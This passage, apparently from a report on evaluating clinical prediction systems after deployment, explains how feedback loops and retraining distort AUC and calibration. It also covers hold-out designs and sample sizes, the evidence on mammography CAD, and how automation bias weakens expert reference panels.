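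Lending may have loops of this kind too. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out that charging risky borrowers a higher interest rate may make them more likely to default. Refusing a loan may likewise make the applicant more likely to go bankrupt. In both cases the lender's records would seem to confirm the prediction.

### Reading a change in the AUC

In both medical examples, the AUC changed because the advice altered the outcomes of one group and left the other alone. If an evaluator knows which group's treatment changed, the direction of the AUC reveals whether that group did better or worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out every combination:

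| Event the model predicts | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Desirable, such as survival | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row. Everyone received treatment before the new policy, the model predicts survival, and the AUC rose, so the policy was harmful. The example with 1,000 patients belongs in the bottom row, where a fall in the AUC means patients benefited.

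The table depends on strict assumptions. The model uses one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. Under the earlier policy, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Under the new policy, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the event is above a threshold, with one group above it and the other below. The proportion of patients with each value also stays the same.

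Few hospitals meet these conditions. Most models use many features, and doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the model arrived. The mix of patients also changes, which alone lowered the AUC in the invented appendicitis example. Anyone applying this table there would have taken the fall as evidence of benefit or harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more complicated settings to future work. They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model that went into use without a proper evaluation may have done harm, not for evaluating new models.

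The warning applies much more widely than the example in the table. One realistic counterexample is enough to show that a high or rising AUC doesn't prove a system safe, and adding more features or a messier earlier policy wouldn't change that. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful policies occurred without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. A high AUC before launch didn't protect against harm either. Yet they found that the monitoring proposed by American and European medicines regulators seemed to focus on predictive performance.

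### Calibration before and after

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved a result about calibration that sounds odd at first. If a model is well calibrated on the historical data and still well calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to the outcome it predicts. For each group of patients:

change in the event rate = change in the share treated × effect of the treatment

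In the example with 1,000 patients, the share of flagged patients who received treatment rose from zero to 100%, and the treatment lowered their risk by 20 percentage points. The event rate therefore fell by 20 points, which made the prediction of 40% wrong. For the prediction to stay right, the left side of the equation would have to be zero, and so would one of the terms on the right. Either the doctors would have treated the same patients as before, or the treatment they changed would have had no effect on the event.

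Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. That is a little too strong, because the theorem covers only the predicted event. If a model led the centre to stop giving radiotherapy to patients who didn't benefit from it, survival and calibration would stay the same, but those patients would avoid the side effects.

The theorem is also harder to apply to a realistic model. With a single two-valued feature, all patients with the same predicted risk are of the same kind. In a larger model, many kinds of patients may have a predicted risk of 20%, and a benefit to some could cancel out harm to others. The arrival of sicker patients could also hide a benefit. Stable calibration is therefore a good reason to ask whether the system has changed anyone's treatment, but it isn't proof that nothing changed. A contract that requires stable calibration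 could penalise a supplier when doctors use its system well.

When calibration does change, the direction of the change shows whether the patients whose treatment changed did better or worse than expected. Flagged patients in the first example had fewer complications than predicted, while fewer patients with fast-growing tumours survived than predicted. Either gap could have a cause other than the change in treatment.

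### What retraining does

When a model's scores fall, developers often retrain it on recent cases. If the model's advice affected the outcomes of those cases, retraining can make matters worse.

Retraining can make a model accurate for the previous year but wrong for the year in which doctors use it. Suppose the hospital in the first example treats everyone whose estimated risk is at least 30%. The developers retrain the model on data from the year in which treatment halved the flagged patients' risk, so it now estimates their risk at 20%. Doctors stop treating these patients because they fall below the threshold, and complications rise from 65 back to 85. The next retraining restores the 40% estimate, treatment resumes, and complications fall to 65 again.

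Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this process mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They write *h*(*ρ*) for the risk that results when doctors see a score of *ρ* and act on it. If each new model learns only from the latest period and nothing else changes, each score is *h* of the one before. Higher scores prompt more intervention, so *h* falls as *ρ* rises, and exactly one score would reproduce itself. If a one-point rise around that score lowers the resulting risk by a point or more, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they start exactly at that score. If the response is weaker, they can converge.

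Convergence isn't much better. Suppose the percentage of flagged patients the doctors treat always equals the score, so they treat 40% when the score is 40%. The first year of treatment lowers the group's average risk to 32%, the next retraining gives 33.6%, and the score eventually settles at about 33%. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but its score averages the 20% risk of treated patients with the 40% risk of untreated ones. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs the two separate risks, which the model doesn't give. Liley and colleagues describe such a score as predicting its own effect.

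Retraining can also remove a valid warning from a model. In another of their examples, a model shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If the developers then fit a new model to prescriptions from before that change and admissions from after it, the drug looks safer than it is. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls for methods to distinguish such effects from ordinary changes in the data, because updates may otherwise remove useful signals.

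In a self-fulfilling loop, retraining strengthens the original mistake. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. A model trained on data from 2015–20 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so from 2020 to 2025 these patients go without it and die. Retraining on those deaths lowers the predicted survival to 0%. Meanwhile, ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital can't tell because it hasn't treated any of them with ECMO.

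The size of the damage in practice is uncertain, and the best estimates come from simulations. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) ran simulations using records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, varying how often doctors followed the advice and how well the treatment worked. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, so it gave more false alarms.

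One model can also distort the data used to build another. Vaid and colleagues found that a model for predicting death had 8% to 15% lower specificity when they created it after a model for kidney injury was already in use. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that a sepsis model that works also prevents some of the deaths that follow sepsis, so a later model of mortality learns from altered outcomes. An evaluator therefore needs to know about every system that might have influenced the same patients.

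### Signs of a loop

The advice can affect patients only if someone acts on it, so treatment records are a sensible place to start. A loop is an unlikely explanation for a change in the scores if doctors treated high-risk patients the same way before and after the launch, but it becomes much more plausible if treatment changed and the scores then moved. A first year without such changes doesn't rule out a loop, since *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

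Outcomes among unflagged patients can also help identify a loop. In the example with 1,000 patients, 5% of the unflagged patients had a complication both before and after doctors began acting on the flags. Ansari and colleagues show that this figure isn't distorted if the system affects care only through its alerts. A loop is therefore a likely explanation when results worsen among flagged patients but stay steady among the rest. Many other changes would probably affect both groups. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists several, including ageing populations, new treatments and different ways of measuring and recording data. The check is less reliable if doctors also look at scores below the alert threshold, or if caring for flagged patients leaves nurses less time for the others.

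If total complications and the model's accuracy both fall, that also fits a beneficial loop, particularly if accuracy falls most on the wards that follow the advice most closely. This isn't conclusive, because a mild winter or a change in clinical practice could also reduce complications. Ansari and colleagues point out that a lack of improvement doesn't prove the model is bad either, since doctors may distrust it or have no effective treatment to offer.

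Self-fulfilling loops are harder to notice because people rarely investigate good scores. A rising AUC in a model that nobody has altered deserves the same scrutiny as a falling one. An evaluator can look for groups of patients who stopped receiving a treatment after the system arrived, and check whether they are doing worse than the original model predicted. If no one in a group receives the treatment any more, as in the ECMO example, the hospital's own recent data can't show that the prediction was wrong.

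After retraining, the evaluator should compare the old and new risk estimates for the same kinds of patients. A sharp drop in estimated risk without a medical explanation may mean the model has learned from treated patients as if they were untreated. Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients' care the predictions affected. Without that record, evaluators will find it very hard to identify these patients years later.

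All these signs justify suspicion, but ordinary records can't confirm a loop. Patients with high predicted risks were already different from those with low ones, so a difference in their outcomes doesn't show what the prediction did. Gower-Winter and Krempl's solution is to assign predictions at random and compare the results. They assume that the effect is the same for all patients and estimate the minimum number needed in each group as

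*N* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²)

where *s* is the sum of the two event rates and *d* is the difference between them. For rates of 40% and 20%, that is about 40 patients per group. For 5% and 4%, it is about 3,300, and even then a test would miss the effect roughly half the time. Giving doctors random predictions about seriously ill patients would rarely be acceptable, so a hold-out group, in which doctors decide without seeing the system's output, is usually the more realistic way to find out.

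## Keeping a comparison without the system

A random hold-out group is the most direct way to find out what would happen without a system. Services that can't or won't set one up have four alternatives, which differ mainly in who goes without the system and for how long.

| Comparison | What the service does | Who goes without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Random hold-out | Hides the output for randomly chosen people, clinicians or clinics | Those chosen, for as long as the study lasts |
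| Temporary withdrawal | Switches the system off for a period | Everyone at the sites taking part |
| Staggered introduction | Starts sites on different, randomly chosen dates | Sites still waiting for their turn |
| Action threshold | Compares people who score just above and just below the point at which the system triggers an action | Nobody, because everyone gets a score |
| Non-users | Compares adopters with people or sites that never adopted the system | Nobody who would otherwise have had it |

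### Running a hold-out group

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, describe three ways of choosing who goes into a hold-out set. A computer can pick individual patients at random, which gives the most representative group. It can also pick whole hospitals or districts, although a few hospitals may not resemble the rest. Alternatively, the service can ask for volunteers, who are rarely typical of the population.

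The software should still calculate a score for everyone in the hold-out and store it where no one making decisions can see it. The evaluator then knows which of these people the system would have flagged. Because the scores haven't influenced anyone's care in the hold-out, the developers can also retrain the model on this group without the problems of learning from treated patients. Retraining is the main purpose Chislett and colleagues have in mind for the hold-out.

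A random hold-out measures the effect of showing the output to decision-makers, including how they respond to it, not the effect of the treatment itself. If doctors ignore the flags, the two groups will have the same results even when the predictions are excellent.

The comparison weakens when doctors apply what they learn from the system to patients in the group without it. A doctor who sees flags for half of her patients may start to recognise similar patients in the other half. Hiding the output from entire clinics reduces this problem but requires more patients, because people at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

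### How many people it takes

In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the system cut complications from 8.5% to 6.5%. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect such a difference:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the event rate without the system and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 comes from the usual conventions of a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If the rates are 8.5% and 6.5%, each group needs about 2,700 people.

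Most of those people add only noise, because the system never flagged them and their care was the same in both groups. If the hospital has stored the hidden scores, it can limit the comparison to flagged patients, whose complication rates were 40% and 20%. By the same formula, each group then needs about 80 flagged patients, twice Gower-Winter and Krempl's minimum. Because the system flags one patient in ten, that requires about 800 patients in each group.

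The hold-out can also be smaller than the group that has the system. If the group with the system is *k* times as large as the hold-out, the term *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) is divided by *k*, and *n* becomes the size of the hold-out.

| What the hospital compares | Patients without the system | Patients with it | Extra complications in the hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equal groups | 2,700 | 2,700 | 54 |
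| Everyone, one in ten held out | 1,660 | 14,900 | 33 |
| Flagged patients, equal groups | 800 | 800 | 16 |
| Flagged patients, one in ten held out | 510 | 4,600 | 10 |

The last column is the expected loss from running the study if the system works as well as the example assumes. Storing hidden scores costs almost nothing and cuts that loss by more than two-thirds.

These figures are optimistic in two ways. The 40% rate assumed that nobody treats the flagged patients in the hold-out, but good doctors would recognise some of them unaided. If doctors treat half of these patients, the hold-out's rate is 30%, and the study needs about 290 flagged people per group instead of 80. Choosing whole clinics also raises the number of patients needed. With 100 patients per clinic and only 1% of the variation in results lying between clinics, the usual correction roughly doubles that number, so comparing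 all patients would take about 54 clinics in each group.

Comparing only flagged patients also misses any effect on unflagged patients, such as doctors examining them less carefully. The evaluator should therefore report results for unflagged patients too, even though the study will usually be too small to detect a modest change among them.

### Scoring the model with both groups

A hold-out also lets the evaluator score the predictions on outcomes the advice hasn't altered. But a hold-out of a few hundred people gives an imprecise AUC, and adding data from everyone else brings in outcomes the advice may have altered. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) analyzed this problem in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*. They studied trials that randomly assign people to receive an intervention or not, and they wanted each model's AUC for predicting what would happen without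 the intervention.

The simplest way to pool the data is to calculate the AUC in each group and average the two, weighted by group size. In the example with 1,000 patients, the AUC was 0.70 when nobody acted on the flags and 0.61 when doctors did. With groups of equal size, the pooled AUC is 0.66, which understates the model's accuracy.

Pooling can also make the worse of two models look better, which matters more than an understatement that affected all models equally would. Suppose that, in each group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a 40% risk, which the treatment halves. Another 100 have a 35% risk and the other 800 have a 5% risk, and the treatment changes neither. Model A flags the first 100 patients, and model B flags the second 100.

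| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC among untreated patients | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| AUC among treated patients | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Pooled AUC | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Model A is better at predicting what happens without treatment, and it finds the patients whom treatment helps. Yet model B has the higher pooled AUC, even though the patients it flags do not benefit from being flagged.

Chen and colleagues proved that the error follows a general formula:

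pooled AUC = true AUC − *αδ* + *βσ*

*δ* is how far the model's true AUC lies above 0.5. *σ* is the covariance between how highly the model ranks each person and how much the intervention changes that person's risk. *α* and *β* depend on the event rates and the share of people treated, and *β* is always positive. A helpful treatment lowers risk, so its effect is negative, and a model that gives its highest scores to the people who benefit most has a negative *σ*. Pooling therefore lowers that model's measured AUC.

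Their correction, nuisance parameter weighting, estimates in two ways what would have happened to the treated group without treatment. The first uses the control group to estimate each person's untreated risk. In the example, the 100 treated patients in the first group count as 40 complications and 60 non-complications, regardless of their actual outcomes. The second starts with the 20 complications that occurred among them and adds back the 20 that the treatment is estimated to have prevented. The method averages the AUCs from the two estimates, then combines that average with the control group's own AUC.

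Chen and colleagues report that, on simulated and real data, this method chose the better model more reliably than using the control group alone. It still needs a control group to estimate untreated risk, and if those estimates are wrong, the correction will be wrong too. A hospital should probably publish the hold-out's own AUC beside the corrected one, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the reweighting.

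### Whether withholding is fair

Doctors are supposed to use whatever helps the patient in front of them. In a hold-out, they don't see a score that the hospital believes is useful, and the benefit goes mostly to other people. In the largest version of the invented study, 54 patients would have a complication that the system could have prevented. Chislett and colleagues accept that withholding the score conflicts with the doctor's duty to the individual, and they think a hold-out may be unjustifiable when the predicted outcome is serious, even if every participant has volunteered.

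Their first argument for a hold-out is that retraining a model on its own effects causes harm across the whole population for as long as the model stays in use, whereas a hold-out is limited in size and duration. Patients whose scores are hidden still have the same doctors and available treatments.

Asking for patients' consent creates its own difficulties. Volunteers differ from other patients, so a model retrained on them may serve under-represented groups worse. Chislett and colleagues also worry about pressure to volunteer, including on members of small groups who feel they must take part for their group to count. In Britain, doctors don't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, but they may ethically need it to withhold one. Withholding the model from whole hospitals lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but care then depends on where someone lives.

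Much of the disagreement is about how good the evidence of benefit is. If a recent trial in similar patients showed that the system prevents deaths, hiding it is very hard to defend. If the evidence is a launch evaluation from ten years ago, the hospital doesn't know whether the hold-out group is losing anything, and some patients in it might be better off. Either way, nobody should bear a risk for a comparison whose result the hospital can't or won't act on.

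A small hold-out with a rule for stopping early seems reasonable for a score that helps decide who gets a follow-up phone call. Most hospitals would rightly look for another method if the system were an alarm that warns of septic shock.

### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

Many systems trigger an action at a fixed score, so an evaluator can estimate the action's effect without withholding it from anyone who would normally receive it. Suppose a clinic refers everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more to a prevention programme. Patients at 9.9% and 10.1% are practically the same, except that only the second group is referred. If outcomes jump at the threshold, the referral is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

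The design identifies the effect of the action only for people near the threshold. A programme might do little for people at 10% risk and a great deal for people at 40%. The design also needs many people close to the threshold. In the example with 1,000 patients, everyone had a risk of either 5% or 40%, so there would be nobody to compare. The design also works badly if staff often override the rule, or if they know the threshold and adjust a patient's entries to get them over it.

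A bank with a fixed credit cut-off could use the same method to see whether getting a loan makes applicants more or less likely to go bankrupt. It couldn't compare repayment, because applicants below the cut-off have no loan to repay.

Over several years, the larger problem is that the threshold for treatment can change. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, point out that the standard method assumes a fixed model and threshold. When a clinic updates either one using earlier patients' data, those patients' outcomes affect who gets treated next. A score of 15% might also lead to a referral in January but not in June.

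Their solution is to calculate what each patient would have scored under every version of the model and threshold in use during the study, then compare patients whose sets of scores are similar. In one simulation, a prevention programme had room for 30% of patients, so the clinic kept adjusting its threshold, which rose from 10% to about 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the final threshold, and the true figure was 24.7. The evidence so far comes from simulations. A service that wants to be able to use this method later must archive every version of the model and every threshold, with dates, because nobody can reconstruct the scores without them.

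### Mammography and the disappearing non-users

Comparing users with non-users is often the only option left by the time anyone asks whether a system works. The best-known case is computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms, which marks suspicious areas on the X-ray for a radiologist to consider. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of the screening mammograms Medicare covered.

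The early evidence came from laboratory studies of how many known cancers the software marked on selected images. Joshua Fenton led the first large study of ordinary practice, published in 2007, which covered 222,135 women at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that with CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women for further tests and 20% more women had a biopsy, with no clear improvement in finding cancer early. The share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared (specificity) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women were recalled unnecessarily and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

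Other researchers disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* (2008) reports that Gromet's group found CAD helped a radiologist reading alone detect more cancers with only a small rise in recalls. Fenton's study also covered the first years of adoption, when radiologists were still learning to use the software and mostly worked with film.

Lehman and colleagues dealt with both objections. They compared digital mammograms that radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it.

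| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Detected cancers still confined to the milk ducts, per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit. The only clear increase was in the detection of cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD costs more than $400 million a year. In a commentary on their results, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for it. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) is adapted from that commentary.

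Nobody had assigned CAD at random, so the centres that bought it may have differed from the others. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for the women's age, ethnicity, time since their last mammogram and other factors, but other differences may have remained. Among 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both ways, detection was 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD rules out differences between radiologists, but not between the sites where they worked. The confidence interval was also wide, and Lehman and colleagues advised caution about the result. The firmer conclusion is that there was no sign of a benefit across hundreds of thousands of mammograms.

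These comparisons were possible because adoption was uneven. Of the 271 radiologists in the 2015 study, 82 never used CAD, 82 always did and 107 sometimes did. Five regional registries recorded whether the radiologist had used CAD, stored the radiologist's assessment on a common scale, and linked each woman's record to a cancer registry, which included cancers the radiologist had missed. No one had set this up to evaluate one product. By 2012, digital reading with CAD accounted for 83% of screening mammograms in the wider group of registries, up from 5% in 2003. An evaluator starting then would have had far fewer non-users for comparison, and they would probably have been less typical.

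*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women from the same period, which instead tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The comparison is useful to a country where two radiologists read every mammogram, but it can't show what CAD adds for a radiologist who would otherwise work alone.

Newer screening AI has better evidence in 2026 because researchers ran large randomised trials while there were still non-users to compare with. Even so, the large breast-screening trial did not settle whether AI support is an improvement, and no randomised trial of polyp-detection software has shown fewer cancers or deaths. These trials can mostly help a hospital decide whether to adopt the software, but they can't show what it is worth after ten years, when the hospital's own radiologists or endoscopists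 have grown used to it.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

A hospital in that position can switch the system off for a few months to see what changes. If it switches off everywhere at once, a bad flu season or a new treatment may look like an effect of the withdrawal, so it is better to choose sites at random or stagger the dates. Chen and colleagues note that where a dedicated team acts on the predictions, a pause leaves its members with nothing to do, while a randomised trial can keep them equally busy.

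Withdrawing a system measures the difference between having it and having just lost it. A trial in Chicago demonstrates that this isn't the same as the difference between having it and never having had it. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 practices with 371 clinicians to receive either a short course alone or the course and decision support. The decision support consisted of prompts in the patient's electronic record that reminded clinicians of possible harms, of what colleagues do, and of their own accountability.

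The aim was to reduce three kinds of unnecessary care. After 18 months, the annual rate of PSA tests (a blood test for prostate cancer) in men aged 76 and over had fallen by 8.7 per 100 patients relative to the control practices, from a starting rate of about 25. Urine tests given to women aged 65 and over without a specific reason had fallen by 5.5 per 100, from about 24. Overtreatment of diabetes had fallen by 1.4 per 100, and slightly more of the previously overtreated patients had poorly controlled blood sugar.

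The researchers then removed the prompts and followed the practices for another 12 months. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that PSA testing rose again among clinicians who had lost the prompts, but not in the control practices. Urine testing barely changed in either group, so it stayed lower among the former users. The small difference in diabetes treatment disappeared.

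If the researchers had followed only the former users, they would have concluded that the prompts affected PSA tests but not urine tests. They avoided the mistake about urine tests because they had also kept following practices that had never had the prompts. The comparison showed that the prompts had changed how clinicians ordered urine tests, and that the change lasted at least a year after the prompts ended.

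Other programmes have also had effects that outlasted them. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices where doctors had attended a teaching session and received feedback comparing their prescribing with their colleagues'. The doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, so about half of the reduction remained. The programme didn't use software to make recommendations and the figures have no control group, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that deciders wouldn't fully return to their old habits after a few months without the system.

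A comparison group can change even if it was never assigned the system. Vinson, Casey and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainability of a Clinical Decision Support Intervention for Outpatient Care*, returned to 21 emergency departments four years after a trial of decision support for patients with a blood clot in the lung. The software, promoted by a physician at each site, helped doctors identify patients who could safely go home. By then, the former control departments were sending significantly more patients home than before, although the former intervention departments still did better with low-risk patients. Comparing the two groups after four years would therefore understate the change since the trial began.

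### Four effects of repeated use

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, offer a way to keep these differences apart. They define four effects by comparing deciders with different histories. Suppose, as an invented example, that these are the shares of right decisions on a given day:

| The decider's history | Right decisions |
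|---|---|
| Has never had the system | 70% |
| Gets the system today for the first time | 82% |
| Has had the system for years and has it today | 80% |
| Has had the system for years and loses it today | 64% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, here 12 points. The *habituation effect* is the change in decisions made with the system after years of use, here a loss of 2 points. Their sum is the *global effect*, the difference between always having the system and never having it, here 10 points. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the system with people who never had it. Here it is −6 points, which would mean that users had lost some skill.

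A hospital that sets up a hold-out among experienced users compares the last two rows and finds a benefit of 16 points. This figure always equals the global effect minus the skilling effect, as Wang and Baiocchi define them. If users had instead learned from the system and scored 76% without it, the same hold-out would show a benefit of only 4 points, and the system would look less valuable because users had learned from it.

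The hospital would lose 16 points if it switched the system off tomorrow, but 10 points is the better estimate of the long-run gain for another hospital deciding whether to adopt it. An evaluator who has only the hold-out can't tell how much of the 16 points comes from the system's help and how much from skill its users have lost.

The separate effects also suggest different remedies. If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, new users make worse decisions until they learn the tool, and should practise before using it on real cases. If a good immediate effect fades, people may have begun to accept everything the system recommends or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi advise interviewing users to find out which has happened.

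Most trials can't separate these effects. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. A common design randomises each case, so that the same doctor sees the output for some patients and not for others. Suppose doctors are always right 70% of the time without assistance. With it, they are right 80% of the time at first, but this falls steadily to 70% as the share of their past cases with assistance rises to 100%. In a trial that shows the output in half of the cases, accuracy will settle at 75% with assistance and 70% without, a gain of 5 points. With the system in full use, the gain would be zero. Wang and Baiocchi proved that this design gives a biased estimate whenever results steadily improve or steadily worsen with past exposure.

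Wang and Baiocchi's alternative, the "double wedge", extends the staggered introduction. In the usual version, sites or people start using a system on randomly chosen dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This works well at launch, but the comparison disappears once everyone has started. The double wedge randomly assigns some deciders always to have the system, some never to have it, some to start on different dates and some to stop on different dates. Evaluators can then compare people with all four histories at each date.

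The method needs a larger study because many deciders spend part of the trial in groups that don't help to estimate the global effect, and this share grows as the trial gets longer. It also assumes that the software stays the same throughout and that deciders don't influence one another, which is unlikely among colleagues on one ward. Assigning whole wards instead of individuals would help, but it also takes more people.

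A service that has used its system for ten years can stagger the dates on which staff stop using it, but it can't create people who have never used it. It might find some at hospitals that never adopted the system or among new staff who trained elsewhere, but both groups will differ from its existing staff in other ways. The next opportunity for a clean comparison comes when the service opens a new site or introduces a system for a new task. It would need to leave a few randomly chosen teams without the system from the first day and record from then on who has used which system and for how long.

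## Testing whether human judges still judge independently

A record of who has used which system also helps an evaluator choose judges. When there is no evidence such as a biopsy result or a repaid loan to show which decisions were right, a panel of experts has to judge them. After ten years, most of the available experts will have used the system themselves.

Experts who see a system's output before deciding may lean towards it. They may also be unable to do the task well without the system, either because they have lost the skill or because they trained after the system arrived and never learned it. Hiding the output during the evaluation solves only the first problem, so the evaluator has to test for both.

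### How dependent judges raise a system's score

Suppose a sample contains 100 true cases and the system finds 80 of them, so its sensitivity is 80%. The evaluator doesn't know there are 100, so the panel judges which cases are true and the evaluator counts how many of those the system found.

| Panel | Confirmed, of the 80 the system found | Found, of the 20 it missed | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
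| Finds 90% of all cases on its own | 72 | 18 | 80% (72 of 90) |
| Finds 50% of all cases on its own | 40 | 10 | 80% (40 of 50) |
| Accepts every flag and finds few of the misses | 80 | 5 | 94% (80 of 85) |
| Never sees the flags, but can't find most of what the system misses | 72 | 5 | 94% (72 of 77) |

A panel doesn't have to be very good to produce the right figure. Experts who find only half of the cases still put the sensitivity at 80%, provided they are as likely to find a case the system missed as one it found. If the system's true sensitivity is *s*, the panel confirms a share *a* of the cases the system found, and it finds a share *b* of the cases the system missed, then

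measured sensitivity = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

This equals *s* only when *a* and *b* are equal. When the panel accepts every case the system flags and finds a quarter of the cases it misses, the system seems to improve from 80% to 94%, although only the judges have changed. Experts who never see the flags can produce the same 94% if they have stopped noticing the kinds of cases the system doesn't flag.

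Dependent judges can also hide a real decline in the system's performance. Suppose the system gets worse over the years until it finds only 60 of the 100 cases. Meanwhile, the independent panel is replaced by one that accepts every flag and finds only a quarter of the cases the system misses. The new panel identifies 70 cases, including the system's 60, so measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 86%.

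A panel can miss false alarms in the same way. If the system also flags 40 people who don't have the condition, a panel that accepts every flag records them as true cases. It then reports a sensitivity of 96% (120 of 125) and no false alarms, even though a third of the flags are wrong.

### Seeing the output first

The best-known experiment on how wrong advice affects expert readers predates the current generation of systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade that the researchers presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

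| Radiologists | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still graded most of those images incorrectly. It is less clear how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because every image came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided score for comparison, and the 12 images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade anyway.

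A study from July 2026 made that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers judged a set of mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues from the study's research group. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when the readers had the tool.

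On 14 mammograms where the tool had raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the tool, so they did not simply accept whatever it marked. The tool showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. Practice could also have contributed, since the unaided round always came first. Either way, the tool harmed readers' accuracy more when it left a cancer unmarked than when it raised a false alarm, and that effect matters most when an evaluator is trying to count what the system missed.

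Suppose a panel finds 71% of all cases unaided, and seeing the system's output lowers that to 39% for the cases the system missed but changes nothing else. By the formula, a system with a true sensitivity of 80% would then score roughly 88%.

Experience seems to protect against some errors more than others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, with and without AI findings, some of them false. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the false findings and only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. With so few readers in each group, this is only a hint that experts can ignore a false alarm. The mammography readers were also experienced, but they still overlooked the cancers that the tool had missed.

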